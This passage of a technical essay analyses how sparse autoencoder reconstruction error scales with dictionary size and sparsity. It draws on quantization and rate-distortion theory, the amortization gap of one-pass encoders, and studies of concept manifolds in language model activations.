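A codebook in m dimensions has exponent s = 2/m, so using k atoms multiplies the exponent by slightly more than k. In this example, with k = 32, the exponent is still small, at 0.028, so doubling the dictionary lowers the bound by 1.9%. Doubling k to 64 lowers the bound from 75.9% to 60.5%. With k kept at 32, the dictionary would have to be about 3,000 times larger to achieve the same reduction.

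A second version of the theorem replaces log₂ C(N, k) with the entropy of the choice of atoms, which is the average number of bits needed to identify the choice, given how often each one occurs. Uneven use of the dictionary lowers this entropy and makes the bound stricter. If the entropy were 230 bits instead of 330, at least 80.7% of the variance would remain.

For data with mean zero, the proof gives a slightly stronger bound, 76.7% in this example. The formula printed in the theorem for this case has a different denominator and would give more than 300% of the variance, which is impossible, so the version in the proof is the one to use.

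Fletcher and colleagues also compared the bound with simulations, using one or two active atoms in low dimensions and one active atom in 100 dimensions. They tried random atoms and atoms spread as far apart as possible. The measured errors varied with N and k as the bound predicts, and the two kinds of dictionary gave similar results. So for white noise, carefully arranged atoms seem to do little better than random ones, as with codewords in high dimensions. But the simulations used at most two active atoms, far fewer than 32, and finding the best 32-atom code by exhaustive search is not feasible.

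Akçakaya and Tarokh's *Performance Bounds on Sparse Representations Using Redundant Frames* uses the volume of spherical caps to derive a similar lower bound for vectors spread evenly over a sphere.

### Dictionaries of exponential size

A lower bound is more useful if some dictionary comes close to it. Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, prove that such dictionaries exist when N grows exponentially with the dimension m. For a fixed number of atoms k, the lowest possible normalized distortion is then approximately

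N^(−2k/m).

The bound of Fletcher and colleagues gives the lower limit. To show that a dictionary can reach it, Jeong and Kim start with one atom. A result by Aaron Wyner shows that a large enough dictionary can cover the whole sphere, so that for any vector, subtracting some scaled atom leaves at most a fraction D of the squared length, where D is close to N^(−2/m). The remainder is another vector, so the same guarantee applies to it. A second atom leaves at most D², and k atoms leave at most D^k.

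This greedy procedure is essentially matching pursuit. It never changes an earlier choice, and its computation per step is proportional to N, whereas an exhaustive search would try all C(N, k) combinations. In this setting it still achieves the best possible error in the limit. The coefficients can also follow a fixed schedule, with each smaller than the last by a factor of √D, so the sender does not need to transmit them.

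Jeong and Kim caution that the dictionary must be exponentially large and that single atoms must represent all signals uniformly well. SAEs meet neither condition. Halving the error with a single atom in m dimensions requires N = 2^(m/2) atoms, or about 4 × 10^115 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. The largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained has 2^24 atoms. Each atom adds m numbers to store and is trained only on the inputs that activate it, so neither memory nor training data would allow exponential growth.

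With 32 atoms added together, the formula looks less demanding, giving an error of one half at N = 4,096 for m = 768. But the proof applies only when m is large enough for the given value of (log₂ N)/m, the number of bits per dimension that one atom provides. For a dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, that value is only 0.018, and the theorem does not guarantee that any dictionary of that size achieves the error the formula gives.

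A calculation with random atoms shows how the greedy argument can fail. For a white Gaussian input in 768 dimensions, with variance 1 in each, the inner products with 16,384 random unit-length atoms behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The largest is about 4 and the input's squared length is about 768, so the best atom removes about 4²/768, or 2%, of the squared length. If every later step removed the same fraction of what remained, 32 steps would leave about half.

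The later steps do worse, however. Subtracting the first atom typically changes each of the other inner products by only about 0.14, so the second step has to use roughly the second-best atom from the first step, and the third step roughly the third-best. In an exponentially large dictionary, each remainder has a new atom that fits it as well as the first atom fitted the input, but a dictionary of practical size has only a few atoms that fit a given input well.

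Sums of dictionary columns can reach Shannon's limit without an exponentially large dictionary. *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (2012) shows that, with the best choice of columns, sums from a dictionary whose size is a low-order polynomial in the dimension achieve the lowest possible error for Gaussian data at rates above 1.15 bits per dimension. *The Rate-Distortion Function and Excess-Distortion Exponent of Sparse Regression Codes* (2014) extends the result to all rates.

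The number of active columns, k, has to grow with the dimension, m. Each active column provides about log₂ N bits, where N is the number of columns in the dictionary, so keeping the number of bits per dimension fixed requires k to be roughly proportional to m/log N. SAEs usually keep k small so that people can read the code. For white Gaussian data with m = 768 and N = 16,384, the bound of Fletcher and colleagues implies that at least about 100 columns must be active to reach an error of 10%.

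### Data that are sparse to begin with

Of all data with the same variance in every coordinate, white Gaussian data need the most bits to reach a given mean squared error. People train SAEs because they expect activations to have more structure, specifically to be sums of a few features.

Chang (2009), in *On the rate distortion function of Bernoulli Gaussian sequences*, analyses a simple model of sparse data. Each coordinate is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise comes from a normal distribution with variance 1. One way to compress such data is to send the positions of the nonzero entries exactly and then send their values approximately. For a mean squared error D per coordinate, with D no larger than p, this takes

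H(p) + (p/2) log₂(p/D)

bits per coordinate, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). The first term pays for the positions and the second for the values.

In a dictionary, the coordinates are the strengths of the features. If 32 of 16,384 possible features are active on average, then p = 1/512, and specifying which ones are active takes about 334 bits, almost the same as the 330 bits needed to choose exactly 32. Reducing the error to 1% of the variance takes another 3.3 bits per active feature, or 106 bits, for a total of 440 bits. White Gaussian data in 2,304 dimensions would need about 7,650 bits for the same relative error.

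The number of bits needed for further improvement differs even more. Once the receiver knows the positions, dividing the error by four takes one more bit per active feature, or 32 bits in this example. The same improvement takes 2,304 bits for the white Gaussian data.

A better code might use fewer bits for the positions. If the receiver already knew them, only the second term would remain, so that term is a lower bound on the rate. Chang raises this bound by p log₂(1/p) bits per coordinate when D is small. In the example, the increase is 9 bits per active feature, or 288 of the 334 bits that the simple scheme uses for positions. The ratio of these two numbers approaches 1 as p tends to zero, so the simple scheme is almost optimal for very sparse data at small distortion.

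The model defines distortion as the error in the features' strengths, while an SAE's distortion is the error in the activation. The two are roughly proportional if the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property, meaning it approximately preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. The model also assumes features occur independently. If some features tend to occur together, identifying the active ones takes fewer bits.

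If activations were exact sums of at most 32 out of 16,384 directions, the right dictionary of N = 16,384 atoms would have zero error, and adding more atoms could not reduce it further. For white Gaussian data, the error keeps falling slowly as N grows. A gradual decrease on real activations could therefore have several causes, including unstructured noise and features that the dictionary does not yet contain.

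### The white-noise experiment

Gao and colleagues found that their power laws for real activations fitted much better with an added constant, and they suspected that part of each activation has little or no structure. They then trained TopK SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise. With k = 32, the error on the noise fell as a power of SAE width, with an exponent of 0.04. The exponent was about 0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small, which also have 768 dimensions.

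For these values of m and k, the bound of Fletcher and colleagues has an exponent of 64/736, or 0.087. Doubling the dictionary therefore lowers the bound by 5.8%, but it lowered the SAEs' measured error on noise by only about 2.7%. Zador's exponent for a codebook in 768 dimensions is 2/768, or 0.0026. The measured exponent is more than ten times as large because SAEs add atoms together.

This difference does not contradict the theorem, which limits the error but not how fast it falls. An error curve that lies above the bound can fall more slowly than the bound at any N, or faster for a while. For the same reason, the exponent of 0.26 on GPT-2 small does not by itself prove that activations differ from white noise.

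The size of the error is stronger evidence. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) reports a normalized error of 6.2% for an SAE trained on activations from GPT-2 small, with 16,896 atoms and about 40 active on average. The bound for white Gaussian data would be 37% with exactly 40 active atoms per input.

This low error could arise without sparse features, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Gao and colleagues found that, in most layers of GPT-2 small, activations at the first token of a text are more than ten times as long as the others and very easy to reconstruct. A few such directions can account for much of the variance and lower the normalized error. Scaling every input to length 1 reduces this effect in Gao and colleagues' measurements.

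### What a one-pass encoder loses

All the bounds above assume the best possible code for each input, but an SAE's one-pass encoder may return a worse one. The difference is called the amortization gap because the encoder replaces a separate search for each input with one learned function. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

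O'Neill and colleagues prove that an SAE's encoder is not expressive enough to match an unrestricted search for the features, so its amortization gap is greater than zero. The proof assumes that activations are sums of at most k out of N features, where k is at least 2 and any combination may occur. It also assumes that the number of dimensions m is smaller than N but large enough for the unrestricted search to recover the features.

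The proof compares inputs with one and two active features. Suppose the encoder recovered every code exactly:

1. When feature i is active alone, the linear part of the encoder must output its correct strength at position i.
2. When features i and j are both active, the linear part outputs the sum of its outputs for each feature alone. The value at position i must still be the strength of feature i, so feature j must contribute nothing there.
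3. The same is true for every pair. If we write the linear outputs for all N single features as a matrix, every entry off the diagonal is zero, so the matrix has rank N.
4. The information has passed through an activation with only m dimensions, so the rank is at most m. Since m is smaller than N, this is a contradiction.

The paper's proof uses a ReLU encoder. The argument also works for TopK and JumpReLU encoders, because they too leave the values of active atoms unchanged.

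The earlier example of three directions in a plane at 120° to each other shows the gap. If the first two features are active with strength 1, the best code is (1, 1, 0), which reconstructs the input exactly. But the two features' directions have an inner product of −½, so an encoder that takes inner products with the atoms computes each strength as ½. The reconstruction is then half the input vector, and the squared error is a quarter of the input's squared length. Doubling the encoder's weights fixes this input, but then a feature that is active alone gets a strength of 2 instead of 1.

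The number of dimensions also limits any linear method of reading off features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares how many dimensions two methods need to recover a million features with 100 active at once. A nonlinear search needs about 920, while linear recovery with a small permitted error needs about 20,000. Many language models have activations of a few thousand dimensions, which is enough for the search but not for the linear method. Both numbers are only rough because they come from asymptotic formulas with the constants left out.

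The theorem about the amortization gap does not give the size of the gap. To measure it, O'Neill and colleagues first used artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in eight dimensions. When the methods had to learn the dictionary as well as the codes, searching separately for each input's code produced codes that had a more than 10% higher correlation with the true codes than the SAE's did.

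A second autoencoder, trained on GPT-2 small, had an extra hidden layer in its encoder. Its normalized error was 5.1%, compared with 6.2% for the ordinary SAE, at almost the same average sparsity. The extra layer thus removed nearly a fifth of the error. The comparison is not entirely clean, because 71% of the SAE's atoms and 66% of the other model's were dead, and the SAE's L1 penalty also adds error of its own.

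A better encoder may not help much if the dictionary is poor. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with an iterative search over the same atoms. On artificial data, this hardly improved recovery of the true features. The same kind of search recovered them almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, so the main problem was that the SAEs had learned the wrong directions. In a test with 100 features in 47 dimensions, a classical method that alternates between search and dictionary updates succeeded with about 1,000 training samples. More data did not close the gap for the SAEs. With 5,000 features, the classical method also failed to find the right directions.

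These two sets of results are compatible. O'Neill and colleagues trained each dictionary together with its encoder, so a better encoder could also lead to better atoms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues changed the encoder only after training. They also measured how well each method recovered the true features, and a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without recovering those features.

Lower bounds on error that assume the best code still hold for an SAE, because a worse code can only increase the error. Results showing that a low error is achievable, such as Jeong and Kim's, do not carry over. A predicted exponent may also be wrong, because the measured error falls more slowly than the best code's if the encoder loses more as the dictionary grows, and faster if it loses less.

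We can estimate the encoder's effect on white noise by using random atoms in 768 dimensions again. Suppose the encoder takes the inner product of the input with each of 16,384 atoms, keeps the 32 largest, and multiplies them all by one constant. The squares of these 32 inner products average about 10.2, so their sum is 0.42 of the input's squared length. If the 32 atoms were orthogonal, they would remove 42% of the variance. But they all point partly towards the input and therefore overlap, so with the best constant they remove 0.42/1.42, or 30%. About 70% of the variance remains, compared with the bound's 45%.

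Repeating the calculation for dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 atoms gives a width exponent of about 0.055, compared with 0.087 from the bound and the 0.04 that Gao and colleagues measured. The one-pass encoder could therefore account for about two thirds of the difference between the bound and the measurement. This estimate assumes that training on noise does not find atoms much better than random ones, an assumption consistent with the small simulations by Fletcher and colleagues.

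## Points, flat pieces and sums of atoms on a curved manifold

White noise fills its space evenly, so it has no surface for a dictionary to follow, but some language model activations lie along smooth curves and surfaces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found these by giving Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed in one quantity, such as a temperature, a year or a day of the week. Moving an activation along one of the curves or surfaces changed the model's output smoothly.

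If the data lie on a single manifold of intrinsic dimension d, the error with N codewords falls as N^(−2/d). Using flat pieces instead of points doubles the exponent to −4/d, and sums of a small fixed group of atoms can bring the error to zero at a finite N. The number of atoms an SAE may use at once, k, mainly determines which of these results applies.

### Flat pieces double the exponent

A codeword represents a patch of surface by one point, while a line or plane can also follow the patch's slope. The k-flats algorithm fits N planes of dimension d that need not pass through the origin. (As in k-means, the "k" in the name is the number of pieces.) Like Lloyd's algorithm, it repeatedly assigns each data point to the nearest plane, then refits each plane to its points using their mean and the d directions in which they vary most.

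The gain comes from how slowly a smooth surface curves away from its tangent plane. At a distance t along the plane from the point of contact, the surface is about ½κt² away, where κ is its curvature in that direction. On the unit circle, where κ is 1, the gap after an arc of length t is 1 − cos t, or about t²/2. The squared error from using the plane is therefore about ¼κ²t⁴, compared with about t² from using a codeword at the point of contact. Each of N pieces covers a patch about N^(−1/d) wide, so the squared error is of order N^(−2/d) for points and κ²N^(−4/d) for planes.

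For the unit circle, the best N lines leave an error of about 2.16/N⁴, compared with 3.29/N² for N codewords. Exact tangents would leave 4.87/N⁴; the fitted lines do better because each one cuts through its arc. With N = 8, the error is 0.0005 for lines and 0.050 for codewords. Storing a line takes two vectors, a position and a direction, so it is fairer to compare eight lines with 16 codewords. The error with 16 codewords is 0.013, still 25 times that of the eight lines.

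Canas and colleagues prove the general result for smooth, bounded manifolds with finite curvature. If E_N is the lowest error of any N planes of dimension d, then in the limit of large N

N^(4/d) E_N ≤ C K^(4/d),

where C depends only on d and K is an integral of the curvature over the surface. Their proof places tangent planes at N well-chosen points. Finding those points is again a quantization problem, but with the fourth power of distance in place of the square and with extra weight on curved regions. A version of Zador's theorem for fourth powers then gives the exponent. The result is an upper bound, so some surfaces allow a faster rate.

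A piece of a cylinder is one of them. It has d = 2, so the guaranteed exponent is 2, but it bends in only one direction. A plane can touch it along a whole line, so N planes leave an error proportional to N^(−4), the same rate as for a curve. This is consistent with the theorem. When a surface has one dimension fewer than the space around it, K is the integral of the square root of the Gaussian curvature, which is zero on a cylinder.

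For manifolds in higher-dimensional spaces, the printed K integrates the squared curvature, which cannot be right in general. Doubling every length should multiply a squared error by four, but the printed bound does so only when d = 4. The proof's last step uses Hölder's inequality, which gives the integral of (κ/2)^(d/2) instead, where κ is the largest curvature at each point. This correction does not change the exponent.

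In this construction, the number of planes per unit area is proportional to (pκ²)^(d/(d+4)), where p is the density of the data. Like codewords, planes are denser where data are common, but they are also denser where the surface bends more. Because K is an integral rather than a maximum, a small region of very high curvature adds little to the overall error.

The planes also help when data are limited. With T training samples and a suitable N, Canas and colleagues guarantee an error of order T^(−2/(d+4)) for k-flats and T^(−1/(d+2)) for k-means. *Multiscale Dictionary Learning* (Maggioni and Minsker, 2014) proves finite-sample bounds for a related method that fits flat pieces at several scales, including for data that lie only near a manifold.

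Using flat pieces instead of points reduces storage but not the number of bits per input. A codebook of points needs about (d/2) log₂(1/D) bits per input to reach a squared error D. With flat pieces, identifying the piece takes half as many bits, but specifying d coordinates within a patch of width D^(1/4), to a precision of D^(1/2), takes the other half.

The mixture of factor analyzers is a close modern relative of k-flats. It describes the data as many Gaussian clouds, each with its own centre and a few main directions. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted these mixtures to activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million activations from each model. The mixtures had between 1,000 and 32,000 clouds. Each cloud had a centre and ten directions, so the largest mixtures store about 352,000 vectors. Some clouds covered a single word in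 different contexts, and others covered a broad theme such as films. Neighbouring clouds tended to have related meanings and to cover a wider concept together, much as flat pieces cover a curved surface.

### A fixed group of atoms can remove the error completely

A curved manifold may lie inside a flat space of only slightly higher dimension. Let q be the dimension of the smallest such space, the manifold's linear hull. A circle has dimension d = 1 and q = 2, and an ordinary sphere has d = 2 and q = 3. Any q independent atoms in the hull can represent every point of the manifold exactly if their coefficients can take either sign.

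SAE coefficients are usually non-negative, so each axis of the hull needs two atoms pointing in opposite directions. For the circle, the atoms are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The point at angle θ is |cos θ| times one horizontal atom plus |sin θ| times one vertical atom. A one-pass encoder can compute this code exactly by taking the inner product of the input with each atom and setting negative values to zero.

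Three atoms at 120° to each other would also do, since every point of the circle lies between two of them. But the right coefficient of an atom then has a sharp dip where the input passes the atom, from about 1.15 at 30° on either side to 1 at the atom itself, and a one-pass encoder cannot produce that shape. (A decoder offset could reduce the number of atoms to two, but both would then be active all the time, even on inputs where the feature is absent.)

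If only one of the four atoms may be active, 18% of the variance remains. Adding atoms reduces this fraction, but only at the classical rate of about 3.29/N² for N atoms.

| Method on the unit circle | Vectors stored | Error, N = 4 | Error, N = 8 | Error, N = 24 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N codewords | N | 0.189 | 0.0504 | 0.0057 | 2 |
| N atoms, one active | N | 0.182 | 0.0498 | 0.0057 | 2 |
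| N lines | 2N | 0.0077 | 0.0005 | 0.000007 | 4 |
| N atoms, two active | N | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

On the same data, the classical exponent therefore describes a dictionary almost perfectly when one atom is active (k = 1), but not at all when two are active (k = 2).

The difference is larger in higher dimensions. The unit sphere in seven dimensions needs 14 atoms with seven active for an exact reconstruction. With one active atom, reducing the error to 10% takes about 3,000 atoms, and reducing it to 1% takes about 3 million.

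Between these extremes, neighbouring atoms can interpolate. If the atoms lie along the manifold and d + 1 neighbours may be active together (two on a curve, three on a surface), their weighted sums include the straight segment or flat triangle between them. The manifold departs from this flat piece by an amount proportional to the curvature times the squared spacing, so the squared error falls at least as fast as N^(−4/d), the rate for flat pieces. On a manifold with a large hull, the exponent is therefore about 2/d with one active atom and 4/d or better with d + 1. Once q atoms may be active, a dictionary of 2q atoms is enough for zero error.

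Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku contains a curve of this kind. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance.

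Gurnee and colleagues also trained a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, with 10 million atoms. Ten of these atoms tracked the character count, each active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters, with two or three active at a time. Together they reproduced the average curve closely, with slight kinks near the atoms, which the paper compares to a spline. Interpolating along a curve needs two active atoms, close to the number observed, whereas spanning the hull would take about six. But averaging removes the variation between tokens with the same count, so the good fit applies to the curve and not to individual activations.

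This arrangement, in which many atoms each cover a small region, is called tiling. Subspace capture instead represents the whole manifold with one small group of atoms that spans its hull. Tiling needs more atoms in the dictionary but fewer active ones, so a strict limit on k favours it. Capture also takes more bits if the sender codes each coefficient separately, because the sender must then describe q coordinates even though the manifold has only d.

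If the data fill their hull, d equals q and tiling is hardly feasible. Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on five Gaussian clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions. For each cluster, the TopK SAEs reduced the normalized error below 20% only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The six-dimensional cluster, for example, needed k = 8. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can use more atoms on some inputs than on others, and their error stayed below 20% on nearly all the clusters.

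### Autoencoders trained on a single manifold

Any SAE that can activate enough atoms can implement the zero-error solution, but training may not find it, or another solution may have a lower training loss. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on one artificial manifold at a time. On the circle, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty used dozens of atoms, each active on a short arc, which slightly reduced their loss.

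Four atoms can already reconstruct the circle, so most of this gain must come from the penalty. With N evenly spaced atoms, the exact code with the smallest L1 norm for a point uses the two atoms on either side of it. Its coefficients add up to (tan α)/α on average, where α = π/N. This is 1.273 for N = 4, 1.055 for N = 8 and 1.006 for N = 24. The excess over 1 is about 3.29/N², the same expression as the error of a codebook. With an L1 penalty on the circle, the classical exponent therefore appears in the L1 norm of the code rather than in the reconstruction error.

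This exponent is hard to see in the total loss. When the penalty strength λ is 0.1, the loss with the best possible codes is 0.122 for N = 4, 0.103 for N = 8 and 0.098 for N = 24. It can't fall below 0.0975, because any code for an input of length 1 has a nonzero penalty or a nonzero error. Between N = 8 and N = 24, the total loss falls with an apparent exponent of 0.04, although the part that depends on N falls with an exponent of 2.

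The best-known numbers in the paper by Michaud and colleagues come from hollow spheres, where every point has length 1. In the higher-dimensional cases, adding atoms kept helping up to at least 10,000 atoms. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 atoms, with λ = 0.1. The classical exponent, 2/d, would be several times larger, between about 0.25 and 0.4.

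The measured exponent cannot be compared directly with 2/d, because the measured loss includes the sparsity penalty, and most of it may be a constant that no number of atoms can remove. A true exponent of 1/3 would look like 0.05 if only 15% of the loss depended on N. The SAEs could also activate several atoms at once, in which case 2/d does not describe their reconstruction error. The experiment does show that adding atoms to tile a hollow sphere keeps reducing the loss under an L1 penalty.

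When the length of the inputs varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about 2dᵢ atoms, where dᵢ is the dimension of the subspace that contains the feature, called q above. Michaud and colleagues think the SAEs had learned a positive and a negative atom for each axis, as in the four-atom solution for the circle. JumpReLU SAEs with a different sparsity penalty behaved the same way.

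The shape of the encoder probably explains why varying lengths discourage tiling. An atom in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE has a flat boundary, which must cut off a small cap of a hollow sphere for the atom to cover only a small patch. But an atom that is active within 20° of its direction for inputs of length 0.5 is active within 76° for inputs of length 2. The atoms of the axis solution have boundaries through the origin, which work equally well at every length. With the best possible codes, finer tiling would still lower the L1 penalty, so the plateau seems to come from the one-pass encoder rather than the dictionary.

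If so, it may not carry over to TopK SAEs. A TopK encoder without biases picks the same atoms whatever the input's norm, because scaling the input scales every inner product equally. With a small k, such an SAE could tile a manifold whose points vary in norm. Michaud and colleagues report single-manifold results only for ReLU and JumpReLU encoders.

They consider varying lengths the more realistic case, and call the plateau probably the strongest argument against the worry that a few common manifolds could use up atoms needed for rarer features. But they are unsure about manifolds that have few intrinsic dimensions but ripple through many dimensions of the activation space. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one example, and the dictionary did tile it, though with only ten atoms.

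Curvature also affects trained SAEs. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 150 synthetic manifolds, intrinsic dimension governed how fast the error fell with N, while curvature governed the error that remained at the largest N.

### When a low error guarantees subspace capture

An SAE that reconstructs a manifold accurately might be using either capture or tiling. Bhalla and colleagues define capture as reconstructing every point of the manifold to within a given precision with one fixed group of atoms, using the coefficients the SAE assigns them. The group can have no more atoms than the hull has dimensions. They also prove a theorem about when capture must happen.

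The theorem has two conditions. Some group of q atoms must span the manifold's hull, and the dictionary must be incoherent, meaning that no two atoms point in similar or opposite directions. Specifically, the largest absolute inner product between any two atoms, μ, must satisfy

μ < 1/(2q − 1).

If the reconstruction error is at most ε everywhere on the manifold, an idealized sparse encoder captures the manifold with precision proportional to ε.

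The argument compares two codes for the same input:

1. The q atoms in the group can represent the input exactly.
2. The encoder's code also represents it, to within ε. The difference between the two codes is therefore a combination of atoms that almost cancels out.
3. In an incoherent dictionary, atoms cannot cancel each other unless many of them take part. The encoder's code must therefore have very small coefficients outside the group.
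4. Removing those coefficients changes the reconstruction by an amount proportional to ε, so the group alone is nearly sufficient.

The constant of proportionality grows without limit as μ approaches 1/(2q − 1).

The idealized encoder is orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits all the coefficients whenever it adds an atom. It allows coefficients of either sign, which limits how far the theorem applies to SAEs. For a circle, the condition is μ < 1/3, so any two atoms must be at least 70.5° apart, counting opposite directions as the same. The four atoms that reconstruct the circle with non-negative coefficients form two opposite pairs, so μ = 1. The theorem therefore does not cover the solution that Michaud and colleagues believe their SAEs found.

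Incoherence is also hard to achieve in a large dictionary. Among 512 random atoms in 128 dimensions, the largest inner product is about 0.4, too high even for a circle. Among 32,768 random atoms in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, it is about 0.09, which is low enough for hulls of up to five dimensions. But the condition applies to every pair of atoms, so one pair of near-duplicates anywhere in the dictionary violates it for any manifold with q of 2 or more. The theorem shows that capture can follow from accurate reconstruction, but it gives little reason to expect capture in a trained SAE.

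### Shattering, capture and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues next tested SAEs on several manifolds at once. They built 48 manifolds from eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every input was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on 2 million such inputs, using nine values of k from 3 to 25.

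They describe three regimes as k rises:

- **Shattering.** When k is small, different atoms represent different parts of a manifold, and few of them are active together.
- **Capture.** At intermediate k, a compact group of atoms spans the manifold's hull and stays active across it.
- **Dilution.** When k is large, many redundant atoms are active at each point. Their active regions overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

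Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. Capture, shattering and dilution can all give a low reconstruction error, so Bhalla and colleagues distinguished them by which atoms are active together. They fitted an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of atoms tends to be active together or apart, after allowing for how often each is active. Under capture, the atoms of a manifold mostly occur together; under shattering, they exclude each other; and under dilution, some pairs tend to occur together and others apart.

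We can predict from the benchmark where capture should occur. The hulls have one to four dimensions and average about 2.6, so exactly representing four manifolds takes about ten active atoms. The dictionary is large enough, since two atoms for every axis of every hull come to about 250. But an SAE with k = 4 has on average only one active atom per manifold, which is too few to span even the plane of a circle.

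The results match this count only in part. The groups of atoms that the Ising model identified were cleanest for k between about 8 and 16, but a more direct measure of capture peaked near k = 4. This measure is the share of the manifold's variance that can be reconstructed from about as many atoms as the hull has dimensions. The peak at k = 4 cannot mean that typical inputs are fully captured. The score may peak there because, with more active atoms, each manifold is spread over more of the dictionary than the score includes.

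### Tiling in Llama 3.1 8B

The same measure gave clearer results on a real model. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and the designs with a fixed target for k used 64, 128 or 256. For each concept, such as colours, ages or days of the week, they added atoms one at a time and recorded how much of the variance the atoms explained together.

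The variance explained levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the number of dimensions in each manifold's hull. None of the SAE designs gave a manifold its own compact group of atoms. The paper classes them all as diluted, meaning that the geometry is present in the code but spread over a large and partly redundant set of atoms.

Individual atoms were active over smooth, limited ranges. On the manifold of years, some responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, and others responded to the decade. Different SAEs learned different atoms, but their codes for points on the same manifold gave it nearly the same overall shape. One would expect this if many tilings can represent the same surface about equally well.

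Dilution also makes sense given that k was at least 64. One low-dimensional manifold needs far fewer atoms than that, but a TopK encoder has to use k atoms on every input, even a short sentence in which only the temperature varies. The test sentences were much more uniform than the SAEs' general training text, so the number of atoms per manifold might differ in ordinary use.

The study also included two methods closer to points and flat pieces. SpaDE, an SAE designed by Hindupur and colleagues, measures the distance from the input to a set of learned points and uses non-negative coefficients that add up to 1. It explained about 62% of the variance. The second method, a mixture of factor analyzers, explained about 55%, while the other SAEs explained at least 84%.

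Sums of atoms have an advantage here because an activation can contain several features at once. If two circles in perpendicular planes are both active, the data form a two-dimensional surface, and a codebook must cover every combination of positions. With 64 codewords, which allow eight positions on each circle, the error is about 0.10. With 64 atoms, 32 for each circle and one active on each, the error is 0.006. Eight atoms, with four active at a time, reconstruct both circles exactly.

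Bhalla and colleagues also prove that if learned points cover the combined surface accurately and the second manifold stays away from the origin, none of the points can lie near the first manifold. Each point describes a particular combination of the two features, so no subset of the points describes either feature separately. Sums of atoms avoid this problem because the part of the sum that belongs to one manifold does not depend on the other.

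## How a fixed number of atoms is divided among many features

A dictionary for a language model has to cover many thousands of features, some far more common than others. If extra atoms keep improving the reconstruction of a common curved feature, the loss may be lowest when they are added there and rarer features have none. A large dictionary could then represent far fewer features than it has atoms. Michaud and colleagues expressed this concern as an optimization problem whose solution closely resembles Zador's theorem.

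### The allocation problem

The problem comes from Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, where a neural network divides its capacity among clusters of data whose sizes follow a power law. In the version for SAEs, feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of inputs, and nᵢ of the N atoms represent it. When the feature is present, it adds an average loss Lᵢ(nᵢ), consisting of squared error and sparsity penalty. The best dictionary minimizes

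p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, subject to n₁ + n₂ + … = N.

The simplest features are discrete, meaning that each is either absent or equal to one fixed vector of length 1. Such a feature has a loss of 1 without an atom and a loss of λ, the penalty strength, with one atom. A second atom does not reduce the loss further. The best dictionary of N atoms therefore has one atom for each of the N most common features.

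If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+τ)), the total loss falls towards a constant set by the penalty as the dictionary size N grows. The excess over that constant is proportional to N^(−τ), so with τ = 0.5, a dictionary 100 times larger removes 90% of it. The order of learning fits an earlier finding, cited by Michaud and colleagues, that SAEs learn features roughly in order of how often the concepts occur.

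### What the model assumes

The total loss splits into one term per feature only under three assumptions:

- Each atom belongs to one feature and is active only when that feature is present.
- The atom's direction lies within the subspace that the feature occupies.
- The subspaces of different features are orthogonal.

The errors on different features are then orthogonal, so the total squared error is the sum of the squared errors on each feature. A penalty on the number or size of the coefficients is also a sum over atoms. The model describes ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs more directly than TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty and whose features share a limit of k active atoms.

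Feature subspaces cannot all be exactly orthogonal under superposition, but this may introduce only a limited error into the loss formula. If features occur independently and the decoder's offset absorbs the average error, the cross terms between features average to zero even when their subspaces overlap.

Features that tend to occur together complicate the division of atoms further. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on vectors from Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two embedding models that turn a whole text into one vector. In the Gemini SAE with 2,048 atoms, the atom closest to "begins with a" was active on only 24% to 39% of words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". Other atoms specialized in those prefixes, and each pointed partly in the direction for "a". This is feature absorption, in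 which the atom for a specific feature partly replaces the atom for a more general one. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it violates their assumptions.

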